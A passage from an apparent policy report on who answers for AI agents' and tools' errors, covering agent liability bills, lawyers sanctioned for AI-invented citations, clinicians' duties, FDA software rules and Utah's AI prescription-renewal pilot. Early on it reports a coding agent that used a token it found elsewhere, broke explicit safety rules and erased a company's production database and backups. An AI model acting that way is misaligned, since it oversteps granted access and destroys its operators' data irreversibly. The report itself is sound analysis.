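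Ferguson's argument rules out blaming the software but leaves open who is responsible. The "someone" who gives the instruction could be the provider that designed the agent, the business that deployed it or the customer who typed the request. His record suggests that he would not hold a provider liable for every misuse. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, and the agency set aside its order against the company in December 2025. The same day he dissented, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. He might therefore be more likely to support a case against a provider that advertises an agent as reliable while stating otherwise in its terms than against one that merely sells a fallible product.

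Brinsa describes an incident that doesn't fit Ferguson's account of tools that follow instructions. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had a problem with its login credentials and found a token, a kind of digital key, to the firm's cloud storage in another file. It erased the production database and its backups within about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but the token allowed the deletion and the platform didn't require anyone to confirm it. The customer could have stored the token elsewhere, the platform could have required a second step, and the agent's developers could have made it stop and ask. Calling the agent only a tool doesn't settle how to divide the loss among these three parties.

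Brinsa also stresses that no rule, statute or court decision yet backs Ferguson's view. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026), but an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has taken a position closer to the opposite of the standard terms, telling Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, think existing liability law can do this better than new rules. Some lawyers doubt it, because the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is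 hard to show when an agent breaks in somewhere nobody told it to go. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and "no one could be liable under current law".

Several bills would change that. One from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of agents liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible under the draft even if they had taken reasonable care. Both proposals deal mainly with harm to outsiders, so neither would obviously help a user whose agent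 overpaid a bill.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, deals with the contracts more directly. It would apply product liability law to AI systems and has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer sued under the bill could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. That would address a complaint from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies with little ability to test or fix the underlying model. But a deployer that misused the system, or modified it without authorisation, could still be liable.

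## What must a lawyer who uses AI check?

A lawyer who files a document written with an AI system's help must make sure that the cases it cites exist and support her argument. She can delegate the checking, but she is responsible for the result. Few duties to check are as clear. It falls on a named person who has trained for years, can look up most of the sources, and could be fined or lose her licence if she doesn't check. Lawyers still file documents that cite invented cases, so the profession is a useful test of how much a clear duty achieves.

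### Why the duty stays with the lawyer

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, as far as she can tell after a reasonable inquiry. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, has a similar rule. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that lawyers cannot meet this duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

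Lawyers must also follow their state's rules of professional conduct, which most states base on model rules from the American Bar Association (ABA). Three duties matter most here. Competence means bringing the knowledge and care that the work needs. Candour means not making false statements to a court, and correcting any that were made. Supervision means making reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers and other staff meet the same standards.

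The ABA applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but state bars often follow it. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. If she uses AI to suggest ideas, she may need to check very little. If she uses it to summarise hundreds of contracts, she may not have to read them all, provided she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found it accurate. She can rely on sampling much less for court filings, because she must review their citations and analysis and correct any errors.

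The ABA also accepts that a tool built for lawyers may need less checking than a general chatbot, especially if the lawyer has used it before. But Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* (2026) cites a March 2025 Stanford study in which research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or misleading answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Those products have changed since, but the results suggest caution about relying on a brand name.

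The rule on supervising non-lawyers covers software by analogy. In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's title from "nonlawyer assistants" to "nonlawyer assistance", which made it easier to apply to outside services and technology. The lawyer should therefore choose an AI tool carefully, learn its weaknesses and review its work, as she would with a new paralegal. The analogy is imperfect because a paralegal can usually explain where she found a case, which an AI tool may not be able to do, and a software update can change the tool overnight.

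### What do bar opinions add about agents?

State bars have mostly applied existing rules to agents instead of writing new ones. Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01 covers agents but creates no new duties, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). The new element is attention to an agent's actions as well as its writing.

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) gives the example of a law firm that tells an agent to turn website visitors into clients. The agent decides to send one visitor an engagement letter, and she could reasonably believe that the firm now represents her. In Oregon that belief can be enough to create an attorney-client relationship, so the firm might owe duties to someone its lawyers have never heard of. Proofreading the letter afterwards would not solve this problem. The Oregon bar considers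 it prudent to require a lawyer's approval before an agent acts.

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is stricter. Lawyers must not let an AI system file documents, communicate with a court or make representations for them. A California lawyer therefore could not use an agent to file briefs unattended, even if a provider sold one with that feature. An agent also may not send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. Lawyers must provide more oversight the more autonomy a system has, and they must reassess the system from time to time because updates can change it.

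The California guidance also makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". This is hard to reconcile with the ABA's contract example, in which a lawyer can rely on a tool she has tested. An agent that sorts 50,000 documents makes at least 50,000 decisions, and reviewing each one would defeat the purpose of using it. California may intend "reviewing" to include sampling for work of this kind, but the text doesn't make that distinction.

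### A brief with thirty citations

Suppose an agent drafts a brief that cites 30 cases on six legal issues. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) sorts the possible mistakes by what would catch them. The table follows this approach and adds illustrative times.

| What the lawyer checks | How she checks it | Time for the whole brief |
|---|---|---|
| Each case exists | Look up the citation | 30 minutes by hand, at one minute each |
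| Each case is still good law | Use a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated a case | 1 hour, at two minutes each |
| Each case supports the point | Read the relevant passages and enough around them | 7.5 hours, at 15 minutes each |
| No better authority is missing | Research each issue afresh | 12 hours, at two hours per issue |

Software can do most of the first check. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, runs a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it cannot find. A flag may only mean that the database is incomplete, but it shows the lawyer which citations to investigate.

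The third check requires legal judgement. Wilson Elser notes that an AI tool may present an argument the court rejected as one it accepted. The quotation would be genuine and the citation correct, so only someone who read further would notice the mistake.

The last check, fresh research, comes close to redoing the work. Without AI, the lawyer might spend 30 hours on the brief: 12 on research, 7.5 reading the cases, 1 on the citator and 9.5 writing. With the agent's draft and every check, she would spend 21 hours, saving 9. If she skipped the fresh research, she would save 21. A specialist who has argued the same issues many times may need only an hour for that research, which is a good reason to let agents draft mainly in areas the lawyer already knows.

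The rules are less exact about this last check than about the others. The duty of candour requires her to tell the court about a binding decision that goes directly against her client and that her opponent hasn't mentioned, but only if she knows of it. The duty of competence covers the rest, and how much she must search depends on the case. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. The client could lose because of such an omission, and the court might never learn of the better argument.

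### What happens when lawyers do not check?

The best-known case began in 2023, when two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, their filing in *Mata v. Avianca* cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When challenged, they stood by the cases and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the false opinions.

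In June 2025, England's High Court held in *Ayinde v Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that lawyers who rely on someone else's research have the same duty. The court heard two cases together. In the first, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist in a homeless man's claim against a London council. In the second, a solicitor had relied on his client's AI research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators and told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures of their own.

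English lawyers have continued to make these mistakes. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) relays a count of at least 25 cases from 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one of them, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor also cited an imaginary case to the High Court.

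American penalties in 2026 have varied widely:

- A federal judge in Ohio found two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline, as Mealey's' *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To ‘Most Egregious’ Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026) reported.
- A judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course and set up clear procedures at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).
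- A New York appeal court fined a lawyer $5,000 for misconduct that included 23 fake citations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. His statement that 90 per cent of his citations were accurate did not impress the court.
- The federal appeal court in Chicago only reminded a lawyer to take care, over a judge's dissent, as UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* recounts.

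Courts often react more strongly to what a lawyer does after the error is discovered than to the error itself. The New York lawyer cited many of his fake cases after he learned of the problem. Other lawyers have filed corrections that were also wrong. Masnick's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) describes a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

### How common are these errors?

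Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the most widely cited count of legal cases involving AI hallucinations. His database had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

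Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system made up. He includes invented cases, false quotations and misdescribed cases. He leaves out most cases in which one side only accused the other, and he does not try to track fake citations produced without AI. His count also misses errors that nobody noticed or that lawyers resolved before a judge wrote about them. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get. Vaquill (2026), a software company, found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in October were American.

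Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings these cases represent. In July 2025, Charlotin said he suspected there were many more than he had found (NPR, 2025). He now says there aren't that many, "all things considered". Both may be true, since courts receive millions of filings and many missed errors could still be a small proportion of them.

The count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. His total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but he had only 117 cases from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, we can't infer much from the decline about whether lawyers are checking more carefully.

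### Can a partner answer for work that a junior reviewed?

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he used an AI search tool to help draft and condense the arguments, and left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. When the other side objected, he filed a correction the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

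In November 2026 the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally. It spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The outcome suggests that good procedures can protect a firm more than they protect the person who signs. The lawyer was responsible for work he had delegated and for a correction he would have gotten right if he had read the cases.

A firm's ban on AI does not protect lawyers who sign a filing either. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, a patent case in Kansas, one lawyer used ChatGPT as a shortcut. According to Supreme Today's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11 Sanctions for Generative AI Misuse*, three co-counsel from another firm said they had not known about it, and their firm did not allow AI in court filings. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) still found that all five lawyers who signed had broken Rule 11. It scaled the sanctions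 to each lawyer's role and released one, an associate, from any further penalty. A lawyer who signs a joint brief therefore has to check the citations even if she believes a human wrote every word.

Local counsel, who help out-of-town lawyers appear in a particular court, may have very little time to check a brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on one who received a brief at the last minute. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that he and two other lawyers had broken conduct rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two.

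So a partner can be held to account for an agent's draft that a junior reviewed, but whether she can give a well-founded assurance about it depends on what she checks. Suppose two of the 30 cases in the example do not support the argument, and the partner reads five cases chosen at random. Even if she spots every problem in the cases she reads, she has only a 31 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two. Reading ten raises this to 56 per cent. She can learn something from sampling about how careful the junior is in general, but she cannot use it to certify a particular brief.

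The partner also controls how much time the junior gets. At 15 minutes a case, a junior with two hours can read eight of the thirty cases. If the partner allows no more time than that, the junior's review cannot support the partner's signature, and the failure is partly one of supervision. The junior is still responsible too. California's guidance tells subordinate lawyers not to use AI in a way that breaks their own duties, even if a supervisor instructs them to. Juniors may also face worse consequences than the partner. In one case, a lawyer told the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania that she had been wrong to rely on the work, and she dismissed her firm's junior attorney.

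### How well does the duty work?

Lawyers are in a much better position than the builder with her monthly invoice summary, because they know they have to check and can usually find the original source. But many of the known failures involve the easiest check in the table, whether a cited case exists. A lawyer who cites a nonexistent case in a filing could usually have found out in a minute, so her failure is better evidence of habits and time pressure than of ability. Studies of how well people detect errors when they do check address a different question.

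The fines are probably too small to change this on their own. At $400 an hour, 7.5 hours of reading costs $3,000, which is more than the sanction in *Leiske*. Publicity and a referral for discipline are likely to worry a lawyer more. Refusing to use AI may also be risky. Steptoe's *Courts Are Sanctioning Lawyers Who Use AI Carelessly* describes a British taskforce's warning that lawyers could be liable for not using it.

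Some proposals would make the duty more specific. Florida is changing its court rules so that filings must include a verification that the authorities exist and are "accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. *Amending Rule 11 for the Generative AI Era* (2026) proposes clarifying what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves. It would also remove the rule's safe harbour when a filing contains invented law. The safe harbour normally requires an opponent who wants sanctions to give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing first.

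The opposing lawyer acts as a second checker, with a strong incentive to look for mistakes. In *Leiske*, the defendants' lawyers found the errors, and then found what the correction had missed. The Virginia State Bar is seeking comment on whether competence and diligence sometimes require a lawyer to identify misstatements in an opponent's filing and tell the court (*VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902*, 2026). Such a duty would catch more errors, but the checking lawyer's client would normally pay for the extra work unless the court ordered otherwise.

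Clients can also lose money through their own lawyer's carelessness. The American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that in *Ader*, a New York case, the court made both the defendants and their lawyers compensate the plaintiff for the cost of dealing with false quotations. The defendants had to pay even though their lawyers had the duty and the ability to check.

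### People without a lawyer

A person who represents herself has much the same duty to the court, because Rule 11 applies to anyone who signs a filing, licensed or not. She can do the first check with a free citation search as easily as a lawyer can, but she will find it much harder to tell whether a case supports her argument, and she may not know what is missing. Commercial citators require a paid subscription, and the Free Law Project is still building a free one.

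Judges often make allowances for this. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025), Will found that a man without a lawyer had miscited several cases, some of which did not support his points. She warned him instead of fining him, and required him to attach a certification about AI use to future filings. But Charlotin lists a 2023 Maine case in which the court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered her to pay legal fees.

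Telling people without lawyers not to use AI would leave many of them with no help. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by Willison (2025), points out that most people in the United States cannot afford a lawyer, so they unsurprisingly turn to free or cheap AI tools. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) reports Shay Elbaum's proposal that anybody who cites an unpublished case should attach a copy. Someone who had to find a copy would probably discover if the case did not exist. She could still misunderstand a real case, and if her opponent has no lawyer either, the judge may be the first person able to notice the mistake.

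## What must a clinician who uses AI check?

A clinician who uses AI must decide for herself whether its advice suits the patient, and be able to explain her decision whether or not she follows the advice. She often has nothing to consult that would settle the question quickly, whereas a lawyer can usually look up a citation and find out within a minute whether the case exists. For example, she may learn whether a shadow on a scan is cancer only from a biopsy, or when the patient comes back a year later.

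### Liable either way

To win a malpractice claim in an American court, a patient must show that the doctor failed to meet the standard of care and that this failure caused the harm. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done in the circumstances.

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this test to AI advice. The table adapts that analysis to a drug dose and shows only the cases in which the patient is harmed.

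| The AI recommends | The doctor gives | Is she probably liable? |
|---|---|---|
| The usual dose, which is right | A different dose | Yes |
| The usual dose, which is wrong for this patient | The usual dose | No |
| An unusual dose, which is right | The usual dose | No |
| An unusual dose, which is wrong | The unusual dose | Yes |

A doctor can therefore be liable for rejecting correct advice or following incorrect advice. She is legally safest if she follows the AI only when it agrees with normal practice, but this wastes much of the AI's value. The third row could also change, because if most competent specialists come to rely on a tool, a doctor who ignores it may fall below the standard of care.

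Jurors may judge the clinician more harshly than the table suggests. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) gave more than 1,300 US adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and 73 per cent did when the radiologist had disagreed with an AI that found the bleed. The lung cancer figures were 65 and 79 per cent. When the AI had also missed the problem, participants were not significantly more lenient than when the radiologist had worked without AI.

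In the brain-bleed case, fewer participants sided with the patient if they learned how often the AI raised false alarms. The participants read short descriptions online, however, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate together.

### What do medical boards expect?

Doctors also answer to the state boards that license them. The boards' national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), set out its position in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). Delegates from the country's 70 medical and osteopathic boards adopted the statement, according to an FSMB press release (2024). Under the statement, the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. Read literally, this standard is stricter than malpractice law, which requires carelessness. But boards discipline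 doctors and do not award damages, and the statement ties the level of scrutiny to the tool's risk.

If a doctor prescribes an antibiotic that an AI tool recommends, she needs her own reason for doing so, because following the tool without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. If she chooses another drug, she should record why, and the reason should generally be that the AI's choice would not have met the standard of care. She must also check any medical notes that AI writes for her.

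The FSMB accepts that some algorithms are too complex for anyone to follow. A doctor may still use them, but she should be able to offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how the tool reached its output. If the software scores a scan without giving reasons, her interpretation may be little more than a guess, but she can honestly defend the claim that the score fits the patient's symptoms and other tests.

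The FSMB's 2024 statement advises medical boards and has no legal force of its own. Some boards have taken similar positions, including the New Mexico Medical Board (2025), which holds licensees responsible for the care they provide with AI. In 2026 the FSMB formed a group to draft recommendations or model guidelines on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision. The group is building on the 2024 statement (FSMB, 2026).

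A federal rule adds a duty for organisations. Section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations bars health providers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the tools they use to support patient care, including AI systems and paper flowcharts. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. For example, an older formula estimated better kidney function for Black patients than for other patients with the same blood test result, which could delay a referral for a transplant.

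In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider regulation where it extended to gender identity, but left the rest of the duty on decision tools in place. The duty falls on the hospital or practice, so an employed doctor does not have to audit the software herself. However, a tool that relies on past health spending, which can act as a stand-in for race, would be covered by the general ban but apparently not by the duty to search.

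### Software that a professional can check

Software intended to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device in American law, and its maker may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises professionals. To qualify, a program must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
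2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions, or gives her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It is meant to let her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition classifies a product by whether a person can check it, which very few rules do. The FDA explains how it applies this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, so a maker can satisfy the statute in another way.

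To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language what the software is for, which patients it suits, what data it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. The most important information should come first, because a professional can't review the basis for a recommendation if too much detail hides it. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure could qualify if it names the guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match them, and flags any missing test results. The building firm's monthly summary would fail a test like this, because it leaves out the delivery details that would reveal a duplicate invoice.

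A professional also needs time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the user is unlikely to have that time. It also says that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may go unregulated, but the same program is a device if it predicts trouble within 24 hours. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not explained where "time-critical" begins.

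The 2026 guidance is more relaxed about software that gives a single recommendation. Such software does not strictly meet the third condition, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency first published these revisions on 6 January without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation". A single recommendation gives a doctor less to compare than a list does, so the change may make a wrong answer easier to accept.

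The exemption covers only advice to professionals. A program that gives the same advice to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, however clearly it shows the basis for that advice, although the FDA doesn't enforce its device rules for some low-risk products.

The test has two weaknesses as a measure of whether people can catch errors. First, software that analyses a scan is a device even if any radiologist could see its mistakes, because it fails the first condition. Second, the fourth condition depends on what the maker intends and discloses. The FDA suggests usability testing only "in some cases", so a program could qualify for the exemption even if most doctors using it would miss its errors. Since the FDA doesn't review exempt software before sale, those doctors may be the main safeguard.

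### What happens when the AI is wrong?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested whether radiologists notice bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
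|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of these images wrong. The experiment probably overstates the harm in a clinic, because no patient's health was at stake and three suggestions in ten were deliberately wrong. The result is still worrying, because these were trained specialists who had a duty to check the suggestions and could see the original images, which gave them the evidence they needed.

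Clinicians' ability may also decline as they use AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight growths in the bowel during colonoscopies, but still performed some without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

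Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. The true fall could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the AI did cause the fall, using it makes doctors less able to check, though they still have the same duty to do so.

A Swedish trial shows that AI and radiologists can do better together when their work is carefully designed. *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports the full results. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. One radiologist read the mammograms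 with low or moderate scores, and two read those with the highest.

In one trial, radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent under standard screening, without an increase in false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that reading work fell by 44 per cent with AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

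This is consistent with the experiment with wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues measured what radiologists do when the AI is wrong, while the Swedish trial counted all the cancers, including the many that the AI scored correctly. A screening programme can find more cancers overall and still miss some because a radiologist trusted a low score. The Swedish trial used the AI to decide where a second reader would be most useful. A radiologist still read every mammogram, but the design did not depend on one person catching every AI error.

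### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an arrangement that would eventually remove the doctor from most individual decisions. The company Doctronic offers an AI that renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The AI then approves a renewal of up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

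Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out a plan to reduce the doctors' role in three phases. A doctor would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor would review every renewal afterwards. Doctors would then review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. If 3 per cent of 1,000 monthly renewals were wrong, a 10 per cent sample would include about three of the 30 errors.

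Under the report's five categories, the duty to catch errors shifts from a licensed professional mostly to the provider. Pharmacists become a second check because Doctronic must tell them which renewals came from AI, and they can send any of those renewals to a doctor.

Doctronic is "fully responsible" under the agreement for monitoring and operating the system, and injured patients can still sue. Each renewal also carries a licensed doctor's name. The state agreed not to discipline a doctor who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. This protection resembles the immunity of Britain's user-in-charge, but it doesn't stop a patient from suing the doctor over a renewal the doctor never saw. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the named professionals as responsible for what the tool does and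 their licensing standards as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the state's agreement not to discipline such doctors.

Courts have not worked out whether the company has the same legal responsibility as a doctor, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", according to Michelle Mello, a health law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

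Before a company in the programme enrols a patient, the office requires it either to insure itself or to carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI. Doctronic has bought such a policy, according to Medical Economics (2026). Self-insurance protects patients less reliably, because any payout depends on the company's own finances.

Doctronic's terms of service initially worked against this. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that the terms declared the company not liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater, as general-purpose AI providers do. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for prescription renewals. It now says that companies in its pilots cannot broadly disclaim liability for medical harm because their contracts bar it. A regulator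 that can end a pilot at any time has bargaining power that the building firm's owner lacks.

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic AI pilot. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). That reason was reasonable for the first phase but would not apply to the later ones.

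The reviewing doctor may also lack the information to spot an error. Doctronic checks a database of drugs that pharmacies have dispensed, which does not reliably show recent laboratory results, new diagnoses or hospital notes. If a patient has developed kidney disease and does not mention it, the AI and the doctor could both approve an unsafe renewal. In its memo, the office acknowledged that such gaps matter most for long-term conditions, which the pilot treats. But it said that many ordinary renewals also happen without full records, and that patients who can't get a renewal may be harmed by going without their medicine. It recommended encouraging patients to share their records, but not requiring it.

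About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The office has since removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It has also extended the first phase, so doctors must review 250 prescriptions in each drug group before that group can advance.

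In October, Yesil (2026) reported in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that reviewing doctors agreed with the AI in 91 per cent of cases at first and 97 per cent after a second review. Yesil, a doctor, warns that agreement does not prove safety. It can't reveal a mistake that the AI and the doctor both made.

The programme is growing anyway. Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Nolla Health may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, although two doctors must first approve each prescription. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions,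 but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press, 2026, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*).

### Do doctors need superhuman judgement?

Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers (2025) argue in *Calibrating AI Reliance* that doctors face a "superhuman dilemma". People expect them to follow AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but doctors often cannot tell whether it is right. A doctor will act on the AI's false alarms if she trusts it too much and miss problems it found if she trusts it too little. The juror study suggests that people who know the right answer will then wonder why she didn't know it.

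There is still a good case for holding the doctor responsible. Doctors have always had to weigh fallible evidence, such as blood tests and colleagues' opinions, and the law requires only reasonable care. The patient is much less able to check than she is. A doctor who knew she would never have to explain her decision might also look less carefully.

Which side is right probably depends on the tool. If software warns that two drugs interact, a clinician can look up the interaction, and doing so is ordinary professional care. If it gives an unexplained risk score during an emergency, she can't see the reasons behind the score and has no time to evaluate it. Holding her responsible for catching an error in the score comes close to making her a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure she had little control over.

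Hospitals choose most of these tools and set the working conditions, so they should do more than remind doctors to use their judgement. The FSMB recommends that they train doctors on each tool, give them reports on its performance and regularly review whether it works. Those reports should include how often the tool misses problems and raises false alarms, which would help a doctor decide when to doubt it and might help her explain her decisions to a jury. Hospitals also decide how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift. If a hospital buys AI to save time and then raises the quota until she can only glance at each image, she can no longer check the AI's work. The hospital may have to pay for her mistakes, because American hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of doctors they employ.

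If the Polish study's findings hold up, hospitals would also have to keep doctors in practice at finding growths themselves. They could schedule some colonoscopies without AI. Patients in those sessions would lose whatever extra detection the AI provides, so a hospital would have to decide how many it could justify.

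## How often do people catch an agent's errors?

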